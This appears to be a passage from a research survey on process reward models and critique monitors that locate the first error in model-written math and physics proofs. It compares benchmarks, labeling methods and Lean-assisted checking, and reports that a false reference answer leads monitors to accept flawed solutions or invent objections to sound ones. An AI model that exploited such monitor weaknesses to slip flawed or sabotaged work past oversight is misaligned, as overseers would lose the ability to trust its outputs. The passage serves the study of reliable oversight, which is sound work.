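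If each of the eight continuations has an independent probability q of reaching the right answer, the hard label is 1 (correct) with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. For a correct step in a difficult problem, q might be only 0.05, in which case all eight continuations fail 66% of the time and the step is labeled wrong. For a wrong step from which the completer recovers one time in ten, at least one continuation succeeds 57% of the time and the step is labeled correct. Using more continuations would mislabel the correct step less often but the wrong step more often.

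Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, say this confuses two kinds of model. A process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will succeed from there. The prediction helps in deciding which partial solution to continue, but an overseer looking for the error needs to know whether each step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that Monte Carlo labels are too generous when the completer reflects on its work and corrects it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead train a model to estimate separately the chance that a step introduces an error into a sound argument and the chance that it repairs a flawed one.

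### The Qwen team's comparison of label sources

Zhang and colleagues first trained a model on a large set of Monte Carlo labels, and it was worse at locating errors than one trained on the smaller PRM800K. They then trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They measured each version's F1 on ProcessBench and its best-of-8 accuracy, which is how often the final answer is right when the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem.

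| Source of the labels | Training samples | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge, the team's own data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

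The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because their solutions are identical and only the labels differ. Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems, where the completer usually succeeds from a correct step and fails from a wrong one. The judge's labels did much better on olympiad problems. Human labels gave the best average with the fewest samples, even though all of PRM800K's problems come from MATH. That result is harder to interpret because PRM800K's solutions also came from a different model. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged only 61.2 on ProcessBench, so a current model would probably produce better labels.

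Best-of-8 accuracy ranks the reward models differently. The team's Monte Carlo model came first on that measure, though it did slightly worse than a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2%. The rankings differ because best-of-8 gives full credit for a solution with a right answer and a wrong step, so a reward model that correctly marks such a solution down can score lower. On the 521 solutions of this kind in ProcessBench, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located an average of 3.8% of the errors, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K. Some reward models seemed to have learned to judge answers instead of steps. For four of the models the team examined, more than 40% of solutions got their lowest score at the final step, where the answer usually appears.

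To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge placed the error at the same step. About 40% of the data passed, and a model trained on that portion did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team then added more data, applied the same filter, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 73.5 and a 72-billion-parameter model that averaged 78.3. The larger model located 58.1% of the errors in solutions with right answers.

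They also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Requiring more than one made the trained model worse, presumably because the stricter rule mislabeled more correct steps in hard problems.

Researchers have continued to look for ways to reduce labeling effort. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rates steps by how far they move a model toward the known answer, and reports better results on ProcessBench with these ratings than with Monte Carlo labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels and reports F1 scores 8 points higher on GSM8K and 14 points higher on OlympiadBench than those of a model used as a judge. The judge did worse on flawed solutions than on sound ones, and worse as the problems got harder.

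*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from Lean. A model wrote proofs in which each sentence came with a formal version, and the first formal step that failed to compile marked the first error. This produced 152,000 step labels without human annotators. However, a formal step can fail for technical reasons even when the mathematics is sound. The researchers used a second model to filter out such cases, but when they had Claude Opus 5 check 60 steps from the two most common classes of mathematical error, it judged 26 of them sound. Even with an exact checker, someone or something has to decide whether a failure reflects an error in the mathematics.

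### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original tests, the open process reward models had average F1 scores between 26.6 and 42.1, and the Qwen team's own model trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5. Among the critique models, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had the highest average, 87.9. Its F1 fell from 93.2 on GSM8K to 82.4 on Omni-MATH, where it located 74.8% of the errors and accepted 91.7% of the error-free solutions.

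Many weaker models leaned strongly toward either approving solutions or reporting errors. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct approved 99.1% of the sound solutions but located only 2.1% of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.4% of the errors but approved only 1.5% of the sound solutions. Both had an F1 score below 5.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026 and several versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table shows their scores on ProcessBench and on LeanPRM-Bench, a new set of 200 proofs with labels from Lean. A model gets credit for a LeanPRM-Bench proof only if it labels every step correctly. Because every step after the first error counts as wrong, this is equivalent to identifying the first error or correctly reporting that there is none.

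| Model | ProcessBench, average F1 | LeanPRM-Bench, exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 71.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 48.2% |

ProcessBench no longer separates the strongest models. The three Claude models score within 0.4 points of each other on it, about as much as one model's score varies between runs, but they differ by up to 8.6 points on the new proofs. All three score below o1-mini's 2024 result, though models are unlikely to have become worse at finding errors in two years. The prompts differ, and so do the standards for what counts as an error. A harmless missing justification is not an error in ProcessBench, but a stricter reader would mark it as one.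 Wrong reference labels also limit the score, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, especially on the olympiad problems.

The small models' scores depend heavily on the convention. Training on PRM800K raised Qwen3-4B to within two points of the best commercial model on ProcessBench. Training on Lean labels barely changed its ProcessBench score but raised its LeanPRM-Bench score by more than 26 points. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that PRM800K resembles ProcessBench in its solutions and in how it treats missing justifications. The model trained on Lean labels has a similar advantage on LeanPRM-Bench, because the same procedure produced its training data and the benchmark's proofs and labels.

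ProcessBench is still useful for comparing small models and training methods. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), for example, reports that adjusting how strictly Qwen3-8B judges steps raised its F1 to 72.3, slightly above the larger Qwen3-14B's 71.6.

The main remaining difficulty for stronger models is naming the exact step. Wu and colleagues scored several models by three standards: naming the exact step, coming within one step of it, and merely noticing that a flawed solution contains an error. Without reference answers, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 84.7%, 90.4% and 96.2% respectively. Sound solutions count the same way under all three standards, so the 11.5-point gap between the first and last scores comes entirely from flawed ones. In about 18% of the flawed solutions, the model noticed an error but named a different step from the annotators, and about half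 of these answers were only one step away. Some may be mistakes by the model, while in others two neighboring steps may both qualify as the first error.

The model did not benefit from the reference answers that the doctoral annotators had needed, and its exact accuracy with them was 83.3%. On Wu and colleagues' own, harder set of 2,200 solutions, its exact accuracy fell to 57.9% without answers and 61.0% with them. They attribute the high scores on ProcessBench to its older solutions, which were written without long reasoning and contain more elementary errors, and to its problems, which all have a final answer to check. On the open-ended proofs of *Hard2Verify* (2025), the small model trained on PRM800K scored 63.1 for judging whole proofs, while the four commercial models scored between 81.0 and 86.0.

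## Hard2Verify and related tests: the first error in competition and university proofs

A proof usually has no final answer that a reader can check instead of the argument. Only about a tenth of the problems in ProcessBench are open-ended in this way, compared with 78.5% in *Hard2Verify*, a test that a Salesforce team released in October 2025. The proofs in *Hard2Verify* were also written by much stronger models.

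### Eighty problems and 1,860 labeled steps

Hard2Verify uses 80 problems from competitions held or published in 2024 and 2025, almost half of them from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of the time, each wrote one proof per problem, in numbered steps and without web search or code. The team dropped malformed proofs and some that had only a few, very dense steps, which left 200 proofs with 1,860 steps. Annotators labeled 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. The published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 proofs were correct from start to finish. Claude Sonnet 4 got 4 of its 72 proofs entirely right.

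A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier one. In a toy example from the annotators' instructions, step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Both steps are wrong, although the addition in step 2 is correct. This rule does not change which step is the first error. But a judge who has to label every step and misses the first error will usually also accept the steps built on it, and each of those counts as another mistake by the judge.

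Omitted cases needed a separate rule because they leave no text for an annotator to mark. If the proof as a whole leaves out a case, annotators mark its last step. If an intermediate result leaves one out, they mark the step that states the result. A reader who instead marked the step where the proof first divided the problem into cases might understand the flaw but get no credit for locating it.

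The labels took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, and all could consult official solutions, mathematical software and language models. Each proof went through one round of labeling, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review. The paper's introduction calls the reviews independent agreement checks, but its appendix describes them as a way to resolve disagreements, and the paper reports no inter-rater agreement. Someone who reviews an existing label will probably catch a clear mistake but let a defensible choice stand, so successive review can produce good labels without showing whether two people working alone would name the same step. Reviewers also had less time than the first annotators. Review averaged 63 minutes per proof, and the 500-hour total suggests that this covers all three rounds.

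### Rejecting a proof and finding its first error

The team tested 29 models on two tasks. In the first, a model labeled every step, and the team treated the proof as rejected if any label was negative. In the second, the model had to name the first wrong step or answer that there was none. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean used in ProcessBench.

| Judge | Flawed proofs rejected | First error named, flawed proofs | F1, whole proof | F1, first error |
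|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 62.7% | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 52.5% | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79.7% | 49.4% | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 25.9% | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.0% | 28.0% | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 1.3% | 28.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed proofs but named the reference step in only 99. Part of the gap comes from how the team asked for the first error. When they instead used the first step that GPT-5 had marked wrong while labeling every step, its F1 for the first error rose to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Even when both scores came from the same labels, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher at judging whether a proof was correct than at locating its first error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23 points higher.

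Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the process reward model that averaged 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. It was trained partly on Monte Carlo labels, which require a known answer, and most Hard2Verify problems have none. Its score is also less certain than the others because the team used 100 of the proofs to set its threshold and, judging by the reported percentages, tested it on the remaining 100, of which only 18 were sound.

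The weaker models mostly erred by accepting too much. Llama-3.3-70B approved 98.4% of the correct steps but also 89.9% of the wrong ones, while GPT-5 approved 94.4% of the correct steps and 21.3% of the wrong ones. On ProcessBench, by contrast, some weak models found fault with almost everything. The ranking of the models roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, so Hard2Verify suggests that a checker may need a minimum of that ability. Seed-OSS-36B approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro established an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. It also approved a step in another proof where Claude Sonnet 4 split the argument into cases and left one out.

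Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its F1 on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6, but a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20b was no better than a single judgment. Newer models don't seem to be much better at judging these proofs. The four commercial models from 2026 that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested judged whole proofs about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had, although the two teams ran their tests separately.

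### Checking small inferences in Lean

Lean could replace some of these judgments with proof, but only for claims that someone has translated into its language. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, translate selected inferences and leave the rest of the proof in words. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model splits each numbered step into small inferences, under instructions not to correct anything. For each inference it records what the proof has established so far and what remains to be shown.
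2. The model rates how suspicious each inference looks. The system concentrates on the earliest suspicious one and a few that precede it.
3. The system writes out the claim behind each inference it has chosen, for example that a new fact follows from earlier ones or that a list of cases is complete.
4. A calculator program checks purely numerical claims. The model translates other claims into Lean, and a separate check compares each translation with the original and rejects it if, say, a condition has disappeared.
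5. The model then tries to prove the claim in Lean or, if the inference looks wrong, to prove its negation or find a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive, because a true claim can be hard to prove.
6. The system traces the results back to the original steps and reports the earliest one with reliable evidence against it. If it has no such evidence, the language model decides from everything it has collected.

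One solution reached the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean verified a proof that a cannot be 4/3 under those conditions, which placed an error at that step. The correct value is 8/5. The paper's commentary gives 4/5 because of an error in adding the equations, but the Lean proof still holds because it shows only that 4/3 is wrong.

The inferences have to be small because a prover can otherwise skip the mistake. Suppose a proof derives b from a, and then c from b. If the first derivation is invalid but c follows from a by another route, Lean will accept the combined claim that a implies c, and the error will go unnoticed.

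Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory and 200 proofs on university textbook topics. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each flawed one, settling disputed cases together. The exact result in the next table includes sound proofs that the judge approved. The last column, calculated from the published counts, covers only flawed proofs, so it is exact-step accuracy as other studies measure it.

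| Proofs | Judge | Right or wrong | Exact result, all proofs | Exact step, flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 88.3% | 72.3% | 67.5% |
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve | 93.7% | 81.4% | 74.1% |
| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 87.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| University | GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve | 92.5% | 84.5% | 68.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. On the olympiad proofs, the system produced 32 more exact results than GPT-5.4 alone, 19 more on sound proofs and 13 more on flawed ones. It rejected 189 of the 197 flawed proofs, the same number as GPT-5.4 alone. It named the wrong step in 43 of those 189, which was the most common remaining mistake.

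When the researchers ran the checks on the original steps instead of on small inferences, exact accuracy on the olympiad proofs fell to 60.9%, well below what GPT-5.4 achieved by reading the proof directly. Accuracy also fell below that level, to 70.9%, when they loosened the check on translations. So Lean evidence lowered accuracy when the step it covered was too large or the translation had changed the claim. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, splitting the proof into small inferences raised accuracy more than Lean did. Its exact accuracy was 53.7% when it read the proofs directly, 71.1% when it reviewed small inferences in words, and 74.0% with the full system.

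A translation into Lean can change the claim without anyone noticing. Lean may then prove a statement with an extra assumption or a weaker conclusion, which doesn't show whether the original step is correct. Two experts compared 135 translations with the original claims and judged 20 unfaithful. The automatic check had accepted 13 of those 20. Some had become trivially true. Splitting the proof carries a similar risk. In 7 of 50 proofs that experts audited, splitting did not preserve the first error intact.

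The system also uses far more tokens (word fragments) than a direct reading. With GPT-5.4 it processed about 125,000 per problem, 137 times as many. Using a similar number of tokens on repeated readings did not produce the same gain, at least for Qwen3.5-9B. On 200 solutions from BIG-Bench Mistake, a vote among 241 readings was exactly right on 51.0%, compared with 61.0% for the full system. The model often gave the same wrong answer in every reading.

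### Fatal errors and small slips

The first error in a proof can be trivial. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, therefore asked experts to separate fatal errors, which break the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix. The experts read 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and graduate problems and recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. The first fatal error resembles the decisive error in an agent's log.

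One of the proofs is meant to show that, among closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. The error in step 9 is fatal because the step declares the calculation's only candidate the minimum without first showing that a minimum exists. A study that asked only for the first error would use step 5 as its reference label, although the proof fails at step 9.

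The researchers tested models without giving them reference solutions. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the sound proofs and rejected 73.3% of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the sound proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. A second score also considers whether the model found the right errors for the right reasons. On flawed proofs, this score lowered GPT-5.5's result from 73.3 to 55.1 and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the best overall F1 at 65.1, from 70.6 to 55.8. A critique that rejects a flawed proof but misses its fatal error can still earn half credit, so these scores are not the share of errors located.

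GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 112 proofs and wrongly rejected 95. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of the 95 rejections to excessive strictness, such as objections to routine omissions or harmless notation. Of the 112 accepted proofs, 51 made an unjustified leap, 14 gave an incomplete argument, and 11 cited the wrong earlier step although their mathematics was right. The benchmark counts a proof as flawed if experts marked any error in it, even a recoverable one. A model can therefore lose points for ignoring a small defect that the experts marked or for objecting to one that they didn't.

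The team also trained its own checker and had it read each proof eight times, accepting a proof only if it passed all eight readings. On 94 proofs kept out of training, this rule raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. A majority vote would have discarded an objection that appeared in only one or two readings. The test covered only the verdict on each proof, so it doesn't show whether the objections pointed to the right step.

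Some of the expert labels may also be biased toward models' suggestions, because annotators could see models' critiques and predictions of the first error. They were instructed not to trust these by default. The paper reports 96.7% agreement between experts and the language model that graded the critiques, but this figure does not measure how often two experts, working alone, named the same fatal error.

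### Two experts per proof

In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) used a design that could answer this question. They recruited 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training and matched them to problems in their own fields. The evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university problems. They scored each proof between 0 and 1, explained the score in writing and marked the errors on a copy. Two experts worked independently on each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. But the main results compare AI judges only with the final human scores. They do not include how often the first two experts agreed, or whether the judges found the marked errors.

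Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues also had two experts grade more than 40% of the proofs in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). When two scores differed by more than one point, the graders discussed their reasons. Even with a marking scheme, graders differed slightly over partial credit, which the researchers attributed to ambiguity in the proofs and subjective judgment. Two graders can give a proof the same score while objecting to different steps, so agreement on scores would not show that they agreed on where the error was.

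The AI judges in *QEDBench* were lenient overall. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. In combinatorics, several judges gave much higher scores than the experts, but in complex analysis some gave lower scores, apparently because they penalized proofs for omitting standard steps that specialists take for granted.

Judges sometimes identified the error but still gave a generous score. One problem asked for a function that belongs to one class and to none of the related classes. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained why the proposed function failed, but awarded it half marks. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to some submissions that contained only the problem and an error message. In the main tests, judges had to give a score before explaining it, which may have contributed to these mismatches, but Gonzalez and colleagues saw similar ones when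 judges wrote a critique first. The critique can therefore be more useful to an overseer than the score.

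## Physics solutions checked with and without the answer

Anyone with the answer key can check the final answer to a difficult physics problem, but checking the derivation takes an expert. Researchers often give the correct answer to whoever checks a solution, as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) uses difficult physics problems to test whether the answer helps a checker find the error in the reasoning or only shows that the conclusion is wrong.

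### 237 solutions to 79 questions

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The researchers kept physics questions that were text-only, needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer, which makes a lucky guess less likely. They used nine of the remaining 99 in a pilot study and dropped 11 more during labeling because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. One of the dropped questions, about metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

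GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution, in numbered steps, to each of the other 79 questions, and no errors were inserted afterwards. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

The researchers judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions, and they used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 questions in the main study.

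### Agreement on the answer, the error and the step

For the pilot, the lead author labeled nine solutions to serve as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labeled 18 other solutions. In the main study, physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models labeled all of them in a form of debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced its own label, and Claude gave a final verdict with all of this as input. The table shows how often two annotators in the pilot agreed, and how often the physicists agreed with the debating models.

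| Judgment | Pairs of pilot annotators | Physicists and debating models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Exact step of the first error | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| Step of the first error, within one step | 64.3% | not reported |

The pilot annotators agreed on the exact step 43.4% of the time, about half as often as they agreed on whether there was an error. If each flawed solution has one true first error, they identified it correctly at most 72% of the time on average. These solutions typically had only 10 or 12 steps, yet agreement was barely higher than the 40.3% that Zhang and colleagues found for agents' logs of more than a hundred steps.

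The 51.4% agreement covers only solutions where both the physicists and the models named a step. Choosing steps at random would have produced 15.1% agreement, and correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives about 0.43. The number of cases is small. The paper mentions 19 solutions on which the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed, which suggests the percentage is 19 out of 37.

The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which labels came from the physicists and which from the models, but consulted two newer models. The author decided 42 of the 237 final labels.

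### Rules for the first false step

The study defines the first error as the earliest numbered step that makes a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier reasoning. The claim counts even if it doesn't affect the answer or a later step corrects it. Omitting a derivation or making a plausible claim without support doesn't count unless the claim is false.

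Annotators received an example showing which error to label. The problem states that a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution says 2R, and the solution uses 2R consistently from then on. Step 7 separately uses an incorrect relative displacement, and that mistake determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2, the earlier error. Step 7 is closer to what this report calls the decisive error, but Yeadon and colleagues wanted to spare annotators a second, less reliable judgment about which error mattered most.

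Under another rule, trying an approach and dropping it when it doesn't work is not an error, but any false claim made along the way is. For example, a solution that applies conservation of energy incorrectly contains an error even if it abandons the idea a line later. The researchers added this rule after the pilot because exploratory reasoning had been the largest source of disagreement when the annotators discussed their labels.

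### Eight models with and without the answer

Eight critique models ("monitors" in the study) then checked the solutions. They ranged from Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak open model, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each monitor reported whether a solution contained an error and, if so, the first wrong step. The researchers varied what they told the monitors about the answer. In the third condition below, they told the monitors that the answer was known to be correct, but warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. The last column covers the 19 solutions with undisputed labels.

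| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy | Exact-step accuracy | Exact-step accuracy, undisputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 0.261 | 0.382 |
| The answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 | 0.461 |
| The answer, described as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 | 0.632 |
| The correct answer, after a first verdict without it | 0.783 | 0.418 | 0.690 |

When given a trusted answer, the monitors became much better at detecting flawed solutions, but they still named the right step in fewer than four out of ten. Rejecting every solution with a wrong answer, without reading the reasoning, would give a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this dataset. This would catch the 83 solutions with wrong answers but miss the other 24 flawed solutions, and it would not identify the faulty step in any of them.

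The monitors seem to have used the answer in much the same way. On solutions with wrong answers, seeing the correct answer raised the share they rejected by 30 percentage points, to between 86% and 99% for every monitor. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share they rejected fell from about 52% to about 44%. With so few cases, this 8-point drop could be chance (95% confidence interval from a 20-point drop to a 3-point gain), but there is no sign of an improvement. Across all right-answer solutions, sound and flawed, balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it, not far above chance.

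With the answer, the monitors detected more of the flawed solutions but placed many of the additional errors at the wrong step. The share of flawed solutions they missed fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, but the share for which they named a step after the first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. When they named a step in a flawed solution, they were right 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it. Yeadon and colleagues note that a monitor working backward from a wrong conclusion would be expected to flag errors late, although their design can't confirm that the monitors did this.

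Having the answer does seem to help monitors locate the wrong step when the error is clear. On the 19 undisputed solutions, exact-step accuracy rose from 0.382 without the answer to 0.632 with it. Accuracy was higher still, both on these solutions and overall, when monitors first judged the solution without the answer.

If flags one step away from the error counted as correct, the monitors' accuracy without the reference answer would rise by 11 points. The accuracy of randomly placed flags would rise by almost 14, so the monitors' gain does not show that they nearly found the error.

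The choice of monitor mattered more than whether it had the answer. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844, higher than the average monitor achieved with it. DeepSeek's V4 Flash rejected 94.5% of all solutions and scored 0.525. The monitors also did worse when they had to judge each step before seeing the next, as an overseer would have to do to interrupt a model. Average balanced accuracy was then 0.614 and exact-step accuracy 0.196, partly because false alarms add up over the steps.

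A full reference solution contains more information than an answer alone. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models solutions that all contained an error, so the models only had to locate it. On 2,077 solutions from PRM800K, GPT-4o named the first wrong step in 39.3% of cases without help and in 43.7% with a reference solution. It reached 49.4% when it first rewrote the reference to follow the flawed solution's approach. Llama 3.1 405B improved more, from 24.1% without help to 39.5% with the reference and 47.9% with the rewritten one. The models apparently had trouble using a reference that solved the problem differently.

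One of their models, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, did worse with the rewritten reference than with no help. It often left the first mistake in its "corrected" version and added false deductions later, so that the solution still ended in the right answer. These models date from 2024, and current models would probably score much higher.

### Changing only the supplied answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers differ in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that the monitors relied on the answer. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with seven of the eight monitors, in which they kept each solution the same and changed only the answer that the prompt called correct.

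Researchers gave monitors 82 flawed solutions, along with either the correct answer or a false answer that matched the solution's. For example, if a solution concluded that a force was 40 newtons when the correct value was 50, the false answer would be 40. The share of solutions that monitors rejected was 66 percentage points lower with the false answer than with the correct one, and 39 points lower than with no answer.

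The false answer made monitors withdraw correct diagnoses. In 177 cases, a monitor working without the answer had named exactly the right step. The monitor accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when the researchers supplied the false answer that matched it, but in only 2 when they supplied the true answer.

The researchers also did the reverse with 50 sound solutions. They told monitors that another model's wrong answer to the same question was correct. The share of solutions that monitors rejected rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly rejected cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the derivation instead of the conclusion. A reader who saw only the critique would find an objection to a specific step, with no sign that a mismatched answer had prompted it.

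Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable to a false answer. When the false answer matched the flawed solution's, the share of flawed solutions that Claude Fable 5 rejected fell from 83% to 19%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 84% to 27%. Without an answer, every monitor in the test rejected at least 37%.

Relying on a trusted answer is reasonable. In this dataset, every solution with a wrong answer had a false step, compared with 24 of the 154 (16%) with a right answer, so a solution's final answer is evidence about whether its reasoning has a flaw. But a test that supplies the answer measures both the ability to check the reasoning and the ability to use the answer, and an overseer without the answer can use only the first. False answers also occur naturally in answer keys, such as the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, a monitor with the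 key will be inclined to accept the reasoning.

Checks on agents can go wrong in a similar way. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge the values an agent passes to a tool, such as the ID number of a rental car. The judges could usually tell right values from wrong ones when they could see the text containing the right value. When the researchers moved that text out of view and left a wrong value visible, all four judges tested tended to rate the wrong value above the right one. The researchers then had a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value before seeing the agent's proposal. With that reference, the judges almost always ranked the right value higher.

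According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), however, models that grade answers to factual questions often ignore a false reference when it conflicts with what they already know. The physics monitors may have followed the reference because few of them knew the answers to such hard questions. That can't be the whole explanation, since they also followed it when they had already found the exact error.

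### Two lucky answers among 24

Most of the errors in the 24 flawed right-answer solutions turned out to be harmless:

- In eight, the error was part of an exploratory attempt, or the solution repaired it. One solution claimed that a certain matrix had rank one, calculated the correct rank several steps later and continued from there.
- In seven, the error concerned something the question had not asked about, such as the phase of a wave when only its amplitude mattered.
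- In seven, a wrong calculation left the result unchanged. In one of these, the same false factor appeared in two places and cancelled out.
- In two, the solution had no valid argument for its answer.

In one of those last two, part of the question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass. The other solution had to count the values below 14 in a certain set. It gave two of them as exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Since both are below 14, the count was still right.

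Two cases are too few to show how well monitors catch an answer that is right by luck. The evidence from the other 22 is also weaker than it looks, because a monitor that ignores a harmless slip fails by the study's definition but might still be a useful overseer. The lead author decided 16 of the 24 labels by adjudication, and the people and models who made the labels knew the reference answers. If seeing the answer influences human readers as it influences monitors, there may be more than 24 such solutions. None of the errors was an attempt to deceive a monitor, so the study doesn't show how often deliberate sabotage would go undetected. The experiment with matching false answers is more reliable because it needs only a correct judgment of whether each final answer is right, and the physicists and the debating models agreed on that 95.6% of the time.

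### Reasoning that backtracks and repairs itself

The eight repaired or exploratory cases show a weakness of the first-error label. Researchers adopted the label for solutions in which each step builds on the earlier ones, so everything after a mistake depends on it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of individual steps after an error "ill-defined" for this reason. But reasoning models write long chains of thought in which they guess, check, notice mistakes and start again, so the first false statement may not affect anything that follows.

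Yang, He and colleagues (2025) give an 11-step example in *Beyond the First Error*. The problem lists five runners' distances and times and asks who had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed is 1.6. The table compares the usual label with the labels they propose.

| Steps | What the solution does | First-error label | Proposed labels |
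|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Sets up the calculation | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Gives Briana's speed as 0.625 | First error | Wrong |
| 6–8 | Ranks the runners with that figure and "confirms" it by dividing 2.5 by 4 | None | Wrong |
| 9–11 | Notices the mistake, corrects it to 1.6 and answers Briana | None | Correct |

The proposal labels a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake (error propagation) and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach (error cessation). An overseer can see from these labels that the solution recovered at step 9, which a label marking only the first error, at step 5, would not show.

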